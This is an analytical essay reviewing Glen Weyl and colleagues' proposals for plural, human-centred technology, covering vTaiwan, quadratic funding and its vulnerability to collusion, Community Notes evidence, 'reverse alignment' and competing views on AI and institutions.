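The history of computing is the best evidence that funding can change technology's direction. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wrote a paper on "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960 and then took charge of computing research at ARPA, a Pentagon agency for ambitious science. In two years there, he funded projects at five universities that let several people use one large computer at once. He also supported Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to strengthen people's collective intelligence. According to Siddarth and colleagues, Engelbart had started his project partly because the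 early excitement over AI alarmed him. In 1968 his team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, on-screen windows and other elements of personal computing.

Robert Taylor, who later ran the same ARPA office, commissioned the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet. It used packet switching, which routes messages around damaged parts of a network instead of through a central switchboard. AT&T, the telephone monopoly, had dismissed the idea. Taylor then moved to Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where he and others built early personal computers, and Apple used their ideas in the Macintosh.

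In Plurality's *Policy*, Weyl and Tang draw a practical lesson from Licklider, who set a clear mission but didn't decide in advance which designs would achieve it. Competing laboratories built prototypes, and the ones that worked became part of the network. He wanted public investment to create an open system before any company could monopolize it. That effort weakened in the 1970s, when Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use, and the agency shifted toward fields such as cryptography and AI. Private companies later filled the gaps, with Google and Facebook handling online identity and PayPal handling payments.

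This is good evidence that a small, well-directed public program can matter a great deal, though one spectacular success is little evidence of how often such programs fail. It is less useful as an argument against AGI, because Licklider's office also paid for early AI research, and Plurality quotes his prediction that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its functions. He expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would achieve most by working together. If he was right, augmentation was the best thing to fund during that interim, but recent progress in AI suggests the interim may be ending.

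### What they would fund instead

Weyl and Tang want governments and charities to spend about 1% of GDP on public digital research, protocols and infrastructure. That would be nearly $1 trillion a year worldwide, which they estimate is at least a hundred times present public investment. The four technology companies already plan to spend about three quarters of that sum in 2026, though it looked utopian in 2024.

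Much of the money would go to open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Plurality estimates that open-source projects have received less than $2 billion from known sources in their whole history, roughly a thousandth of what venture capitalists have invested. The estimate can't capture the full cost, since volunteers and company employees do much of the work. Mission-driven organizations would qualify too. Plurality treats OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, though imperfect ones, because neither was set up only to maximize profit. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's place among the leading technocrats.

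They suggest raising the money through taxes on online advertising, on the data people exchange for free services, and on large concentrations of computing power. The computing tax would also discourage companies from training dangerous models outside public oversight. They cite as a precedent the American fuel tax, which truckers opposed until the government promised to spend the revenue on roads. But truckers needed roads, while cloud companies would be paying for public alternatives to their own products.

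The joint paper of 2021 says more about how to choose projects. Siddarth and colleagues proposed three principles to replace competition, autonomy and centralization:

- *Complementarity* means giving up the goal of automating human labor and designing systems that support workers. Researchers would check afterwards what each technology did to jobs, and harms would call for both redistribution and the creation of better jobs.
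- *Participation* means paying and crediting the people whose data and labor go into AI. A community whose data trains a model would have a say in its design and share any profit.
- *Mutualism* means taking responsibility for a technology's effect on who holds wealth and power, and reporting that effect as companies now report their environmental impact.

The authors supported work on AI safety, ethics and redistribution, but thought it could not fix the underlying problem, just as a more diverse aristocracy could not have fixed the injustice of old-regime France. They preferred projects that didn't pursue AGI at all, such as Wikipedia or eBird, where birdwatchers have uploaded more than a billion records. They admitted that they had no empirical measure of what such projects achieve together, because research programs aren't set up to measure this kind of value. That may be true, but without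 such a measure funders can't compare these projects with AI.

It is also hard to judge in advance whether a technology will complement workers. Programming assistants like Copilot, praised in the 2021 paper, have since developed into agents that can finish whole jobs alone, so money spent on tools that help workers can also fund the development of tools that replace them.

### Finding agreement in Taiwan

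The book's main working example is vTaiwan, a consultation process created in Taiwan by volunteers from a community of civic-minded programmers. It uses Polis, an open-source program in which participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike, maps the groups for everyone to see, and highlights statements that win support across groups.

This can produce a different winner from an ordinary poll. Suppose 900 participants side with taxi drivers and 100 side with Uber. If 95% of the first group and 5% of the second accept a statement, it has 86% support overall. A statement accepted by 75% of each group has only 75%. The first would win a poll, but a search for common ground would favor the second.

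The first test, in August 2015, concerned Uber, according to the Computational Democracy Project, the organization behind Polis. MIT Technology Review reported that participants kept refining their statements to win more votes and ended with seven that almost everybody accepted. One would have required private passenger vehicles to be registered, and another would have let drivers work for several fleets. Tang brought the seven statements to talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted similar rules.

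This process required face-to-face negotiation as well as software. *Sorting a Public?*, an academic study of vTaiwan, tries to separate the influence of the algorithm from that of the moderators and the comments. As a rule of thumb, Buterin attributes about 20% of the success of governance to formal mechanisms and about 80% to the structure of the discussion beforehand.

The record is good but uncertain. In Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, Weyl and Tang report 28 detailed deliberations, 80% of which led to legislative action, and about 200,000 users at the peak. Democracy Technologies gives 26 issues by 2018, with 80% leading to "some decisive government action", and describes the 200,000 as people on a mailing list. Government action includes more than legislation, and people on a mailing list didn't necessarily take part. These figures also don't show what the government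 would have done anyway. The organizers mostly chose questions about digital technology, which may be easier to settle than old quarrels over land or religion.

Participation in vTaiwan fell after Covid stopped the face-to-face meetings. The process took a lot of volunteers' time, and the government had no duty to respond. In 2023 vTaiwan's organizers tried to revive it, partly by working with OpenAI on public input into AI. Join, a simpler government platform, has lasted better. Officials have to answer any proposal that gets enough support there, and roughly half the population has used it. Weyl and Tang also point to Taiwan's economic growth, about 3% a year over a decade compared with less than 2% in the OECD, but they don't claim to have shown that digital democracy caused it. Exports of electronics and information products, which equal about 31% of the economy, are a more likely explanation.

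### Paying for what people share

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) designed quadratic funding to pay for public goods such as open-source software. A sponsor provides a matching fund, and members of the public give to the projects they value. To find a project's total, the organizers take the square root of each gift, add the roots and square the sum. If 100 people give $1 each, the roots add up to 100 and the project gets $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the root is 10, so the project gets $100 and the sponsor pays nothing.

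The formula is meant to correct for free riding. Someone who gives a dollar to a park pays all of it but enjoys only a small part of the benefit, so people usually give too little. Under the formula, if one of 100 equal donors gives slightly more, the park's funding rises by about 100 times the extra amount. Each donor therefore keeps giving until another dollar spent on the park is worth only one cent to her. That last dollar is then worth $1 to the 100 donors combined, which equals its cost.

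This result depends on people acting separately and on a sponsor with enough money. A thousand gifts of $1 would require a match of $999,000. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, studied Gitcoin, a platform that uses the method, and found that matching funds ran out early in its funding rounds. According to Plurality's *Social Markets*, Gitcoin and similar platforms have channeled more than $100 million in all. (The book's own Gitcoin page had raised $332.84 from 87 people by February 2024.)

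Cheating is a bigger problem. Multiplying out the square shows that the sponsor pays $2 for every pair of people who each give $1, so anyone who can invent donors can take the match. A person who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts creates 4,950 pairs and collects $10,000 for her own project. Real people can cheat too. Two partners who each give $1,000 to a project they control get $4,000 back, and they can double larger sums the same way until the fund is empty. RadicalxChange, the foundation Weyl started, acknowledges the dangers of collusion and fake identities in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*.

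Buterin's partial remedy limits the funding each pair of donors can attract and reduces it further when the two support the same projects. He concedes that someone with many fake accounts can still take too much. The remedy also penalizes honest people who often work together, such as members of a close neighborhood association, because they can look much like a ring of cheats.

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) reports on a crowdfunding platform that replaced its original formula with one that takes donors' connections into account. The researchers traced the old formula's problems to its assumption that people are isolated and selfish, a criticism similar to the one Weyl made of *Radical Markets* in 2020. The new version reached an 89% adoption rate on the platform and has distributed more than $4 million. In simulations, it also produced better results for participants overall,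 but simulated donors behave as their designers assume, and the researchers had built the formula for one particular community.

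## The superintelligence that society already has, 2025 and 2026

In talks at Harvard on November 19, 2025, and at Columbia on December 1, Weyl argued that society already has superintelligences. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said institutions qualify because they can do things that no individual can. He wants engineers to treat AI as another way to map and extend human relationships, rather than as a machine that takes in information and acts on it independently.

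Weyl argued that engineers who separate AI from people make it dangerous, because it no longer gets the feedback that would keep it in balance. They also make it less useful, because it has no place in how people produce things. He contrasted this separation with kaizen, a Japanese practice in which factory workers learn enough about the whole production process to improve their own step. Nobody can teach every worker everything about a car, so managers have to bet on which information matters most.

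In a discussion of whether East or West would win at AI, Weyl said that in a race toward a wall, the winner is whoever swerves. Whether that's true depends on what the wall represents. If it is wasted money, a country gains by changing course whatever its rival does, which is close to the 2021 claim that the race with China is a false one. If it is a machine that nobody can control, one country changing course isn't enough, because its rival could still build the machine and harm both.

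### Does the new definition answer the worry?

People who fear superintelligence usually mean a machine that outperforms both individuals and institutions and pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Calling a corporation superintelligent doesn't make such a machine less likely or easier to control, so to that extent Weyl doesn't address their fear.

The comparison is still useful, though not very reassuring. Corporations and states often pursue goals that few of their members would choose, and some have done enormous harm. But they have always depended on people who could quit, strike, leak documents or refuse orders, and a machine that didn't need people would not be subject to that check.

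Weyl's account of intelligence doesn't rule out such a machine. After the Harvard talk, he said that whether a system completes a task as a human would matters less than whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information with an internal logic. A group of AI agents that check each other's work could meet this standard with no people involved.

His claim about usefulness is easier to test. The abstract that the Berkman Klein Center published for the Harvard talk mentions the "disappointing real-world performance" of artificial superintelligence. The complaint was fair at the time, but AI's rapid progress on the Remote Labor Index over the following year has made it outdated.

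### Common knowledge and labeled posts

Weyl thinks a group's intelligence depends on common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, knows that the others know, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody can be sure what the others think. When a child laughs, the crowd learns nothing new about the emperor, but everyone now knows that the others heard the laugh too, so each person can speak without fear of being the only one.

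The philosopher David Lewis described this idea in 1969, and the game theorist Robert Aumann gave it mathematical form in 1976. An endless chain of certainty is impossible in practice, so economists often use a weaker version, in which everyone thinks a fact is likely, thinks it likely that everyone else does too, and so on. Suppose a dissident gains 1 if others join her protest and loses 3 if she protests alone. She should go only if she is more than 75% sure that others will join, and they face the same decision. They may all privately hate the government and still stay home until a public event makes each of them confident enough that the others will come.

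At Columbia, Weyl used this idea to explain China's "50 Cent Army", which floods social media with distraction and division to stop the public from forming shared understandings. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute, he also cited research showing that people on Western platforms badly misjudge how far their political opponents tolerate violence. The errors get worse when people guess what others believe about other people.

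His remedy is to label posts with the communities that endorse or reject them. A union member might learn, for example, that a post on wages united her union but divided her church. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that would identify communities from declared membership or shared attitudes, then promote posts that "bridge" a community's internal divisions or "balance" them by representing each side fairly.

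The plan would also change who pays for the platform. Individuals and communities would buy subscriptions that give more weight to the content they value, and advertisers could pay to reach communities that agreed to be advertised to. The platform would subsidize new and underserved communities until they could cover their own costs.

Such labels could correct people's mistakes about each other, but they could also show a reader what her own side expects her to think and make her less willing to judge a post for herself. Subscriptions favor communities with money, and the subsidies would only partly offset this. Weyl and colleagues offer the design as an illustration for platform builders, so it still needs a trial, although bridging has already been tried on a very large scale.

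### The evidence from Community Notes

Community Notes is a system on X, formerly Twitter, in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Twitter launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021, and at first a note needed only a large enough share of favorable ratings. Since February 28, 2022, it has needed support from people who usually disagree. X says it shows a note to the public if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

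The algorithm doesn't know anyone's politics. It infers positions from past ratings, using a model that can be written like this:

*predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)*

The last term captures support that comes from a shared viewpoint, and what remains is the note's helpfulness. A note needs at least five ratings and a helpfulness score of about 0.4 to appear.

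Suppose 90 raters have position +1 and 10 have position −1, all are equally lenient, and the baseline is 0.3. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. If the 90 all like a note and the 10 all reject it, the model fits the ratings with a note position of 0.5 and a helpfulness of only 0.2, so the note stays hidden. If 75% of each group like another note, its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.45, so it appears. The earlier majority rule, which had a threshold of 84%, would have shown the first note and hidden the second. (The real system also shrinks its estimates toward zero, which matters most when there are few ratings.)

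The new algorithm may have affected how the volunteers behave. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. Contributors became less divided into two opposing camps, even among those active in both periods. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Ten outside evaluators gave a sample of the later notes higher scores on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Twitter was also expanding the program at the time, so the algorithm may not have caused all of these changes.

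The evidence on resharing is better. For *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) collected data on 237,677 posts. They matched posts that got a public note with similar posts that didn't, and compared how reposting changed in each group. Notes reduced later reposts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post.

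Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, used a different method on 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023. For each post with a public note, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without notes that had spread in the same way until the note appeared. After that point, reposts were 46.1% lower than in the synthetic control. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour early and found no effect during that hour, as expected if the method works. Part of the gap between 46% and 62% may come from timing, since Chuai and colleagues found that the effect grew from about 25% in the program's first months to about 70% by mid-2024.

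Over a post's whole life, though, Slaughter and colleagues found only 11.6% fewer reposts. The two figures imply that about three quarters of the reposting happens before the note arrives. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median note took 18 hours to appear, while posts got half their reposts in about six hours. This delay may also be why a later analysis by the same group found no effect on engagement with misinformation, a result that *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) calls curious.

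*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), since updated with data to June 2026, found that only about 10% of notes qualify to appear and that the share has been falling since May 2024. An accurate note is less likely to appear the more polarizing its subject, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). This is hard to avoid, because a note can't win support from both sides when they disagree about the facts. The Straits Times reported in *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) that before the 2026 American midterm elections, Community Notes failed to flag the vast majority of the false election claims that the rating company NewsGuard examined. Some came from Elon Musk, who owns X. So bridging is weakest on the most divisive questions, where Weyl most wants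 it to help.

A small group of raters also has a lot of influence over Community Notes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are more polarized than the rest. When they reran X's published algorithm with different groups of raters, whether a note was shown often depended on a few dozen people.

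AI now writes many of the notes. According to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight bots write 50% of them. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six dominant ones. People still rate the notes, which is fairly close to the partnership between AI and people that Weyl recommends. But X now writes many of the corrections and also owns the system that ranks them.

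### Reverse alignment

In July 2026 Weyl published a broader program with James Evans, who had also signed the 2021 paper, and Chris White, who runs a laboratory at Microsoft. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Weyl, Evans and White (2026) argue that alignment has two sides. Researchers work on making AI systems fit human values, but few people prepare society for them. They call this second side "reverse alignment", which means creating or redesigning institutions, norms, skills and rules so that societies can use AI safely and share the benefits.

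They expect three kinds of failure without it:

- *Productivity without prosperity*: employers reorganize work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move, so most people don't share in the gains.
- *Execution without verification*: AI makes text, images and code very cheap, but people don't have the time to check them all, so decisions become easier to automate than to justify.
- *Capacity without constraint*: AI makes governments and large organizations better at monitoring people, and power moves to the center unless rights of appeal and civil liberties grow stronger too.

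The essay sets out a dozen "grand challenges" in response, one of which concerns law. Investigating someone or building a legal case used to take so much effort that officials couldn't pursue every grudge. AI removes much of that effort, mainly to the benefit of the executive branch, which already runs government agencies. The authors want permanent records of government decisions that use AI, AI models that help citizens contest those decisions, and legislatures with their own technical experts. The US Congress gave up one source of technical advice in 1995, when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment.

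Another challenge is identifying people online once AI can imitate anyone. The authors propose "personhood credentials", which would let someone prove that she is a unique human without revealing who she is. These would make it much harder to invent donors under quadratic funding, though real people could still collude. They also want credentials based on relationships. In their example, a person could get access to a system if two friends who were already trusted members vouched for her. Two dishonest members could then admit any number of fake members, unless the system limited how often they could vouch.

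The authors also want AI companies to pay for the data they train on. They argue that companies already produce the figures needed to set prices, though critics say nobody could price so much material. A developer's mix of sources indicates how to divide the money among them, and scaling laws, which relate the amount of data to a model's performance, indicate how much to pay in total. Organizations like those that collect royalties for musicians could distribute the money.

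This would work better for a broad category, such as medical journals, than for a single article. Scaling laws also show diminishing returns, which could make the payments small. Suppose a model's value rises with the tenth root of the amount of data, so that doubling the data adds about 7%. If each contributor were paid only for the value her data adds to everyone else's, contributors would together receive a tenth of the model's value, even though the model would be worthless without any data. They would have to bargain together to get more.

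The essay's emphasis differs from the 2021 paper's, which called autonomy a mistaken goal and doubted that safety research could fix the underlying problem. Weyl and colleagues now say that alignment researchers have "rightly focused" on making systems pursue compatible goals. They don't ask laboratories to abandon AGI, and they say they don't want to temper enthusiasm for what AI can do. They complain that only a tiny fraction of the money spent on more capable AI goes to the institutions that have to absorb it. They don't set a spending target, unlike *Plurality*, which asked for about 1% of GDP.

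Weyl may not have changed his mind. A 23-member coalition with varied political views contributed to and supported the essay, and a text that so many people can accept probably leaves out what divides them. Eight months earlier, he had told the Harvard audience that separating AI from people was a mistake. The essay's last part, "Becoming Superintelligence, Together", also takes up the theme of his talks.

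The program may be too slow to keep up with AI. The authors compare the task to adapting to industrialization, electrification and the internet, each of which took decades of deliberate investment. They also warn that AI is advancing far faster than institutions can. If both are true, more money for institutions may not be enough unless AI slows down or institutions change much faster than they ever have.

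They also say that Community Notes "roughly halve" the resharing of posts they annotate. This is about right for reposts made after a note appears, but not for a post's total reposts.

### Are organizations the bottleneck?

Weyl and colleagues claim that the way organizations work is the "true bottleneck" to massive productivity gains from AI. They compare companies that use AI only to speed up existing jobs to factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the old layout. The larger gains came when owners redesigned their factories around small motors.

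Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide a good test in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using public activity and usage records from Microsoft. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools together, developers made 180% more "commits", or recorded sets of changes to code, and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases.

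The comparison slightly exaggerates the loss. According to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the 180% increase in commits includes work by agents that run on their own, but the researchers didn't estimate those agents' effect on releases because they can't release software directly. Without them, commits still rose by 140%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, final output under the standard formula is proportional to (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *A* is AI's output and *H* is human effort. If *A* and *H* start out equal, doubling *A* alone raises final output by 21%, and even unlimited *A* raises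 it by only 26%.

This supports the claim that human work limits the gains, but it doesn't show that redesigning organizations would remove the limit. Many developers on GitHub work alone, and the study leaves out most software that companies build for internal use, where redesign might help most. Better AI could also take over the reviewing. Customers may be a bottleneck too, since the number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose but their total use in the first three months didn't.

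### Two other views of AI and institutions

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi take a position close to the one in Weyl's talks. They build on their work with Evans, which treats large AI models as social technologies, like markets and bureaucracies, rather than as agents in the making. A language model connects its user with the people who wrote its training texts, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi regard all-powerful AGI as a myth from 1990s science fiction. They say the real "Singularity", a change that transforms human life, began with the Industrial Revolution and has been much messier than the myth.

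They are probably right that AI's effects will depend on the institutions around it. But an idea that comes from science fiction can still be true. They also describe language models as producing texts that "loosely approximate human reasoning". But a machine built from other people's words can do work that none of those people could do, and the description is hard to reconcile with the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026.

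The economist Roger Myerson, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on mechanism design, thinks AI could differ from earlier technologies. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, published that September, Myerson (2026) argues that motors replaced muscles and electric communication made human brains more useful. Together they created many middle-class jobs in large organizations, which may have helped democracy spread. AI, he argues, substitutes for human intelligence itself. It threatens the "networkers", who could work over the internet during the pandemic, more than the "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Myerson fears that organizations will grow larger and be directed by fewer people.

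Weyl's definition has a serious problem, because a corporation could become more capable while most of its staff lost their jobs and still count as a superintelligence. Weyl wants people to stay involved, but calling the corporation intelligent gives its owners no reason to keep employing them.

Myerson nevertheless reaches some similar conclusions, without relying on the claim that AGI is a myth or a mistake. He wants societies to strengthen the local foundations of their political institutions so that AI doesn't concentrate power. He also suggests taxing AI to subsidize human education, because people may invest less in their skills if employers will pay less for those skills. He asks for the most caution in the countries that adopt AI first.
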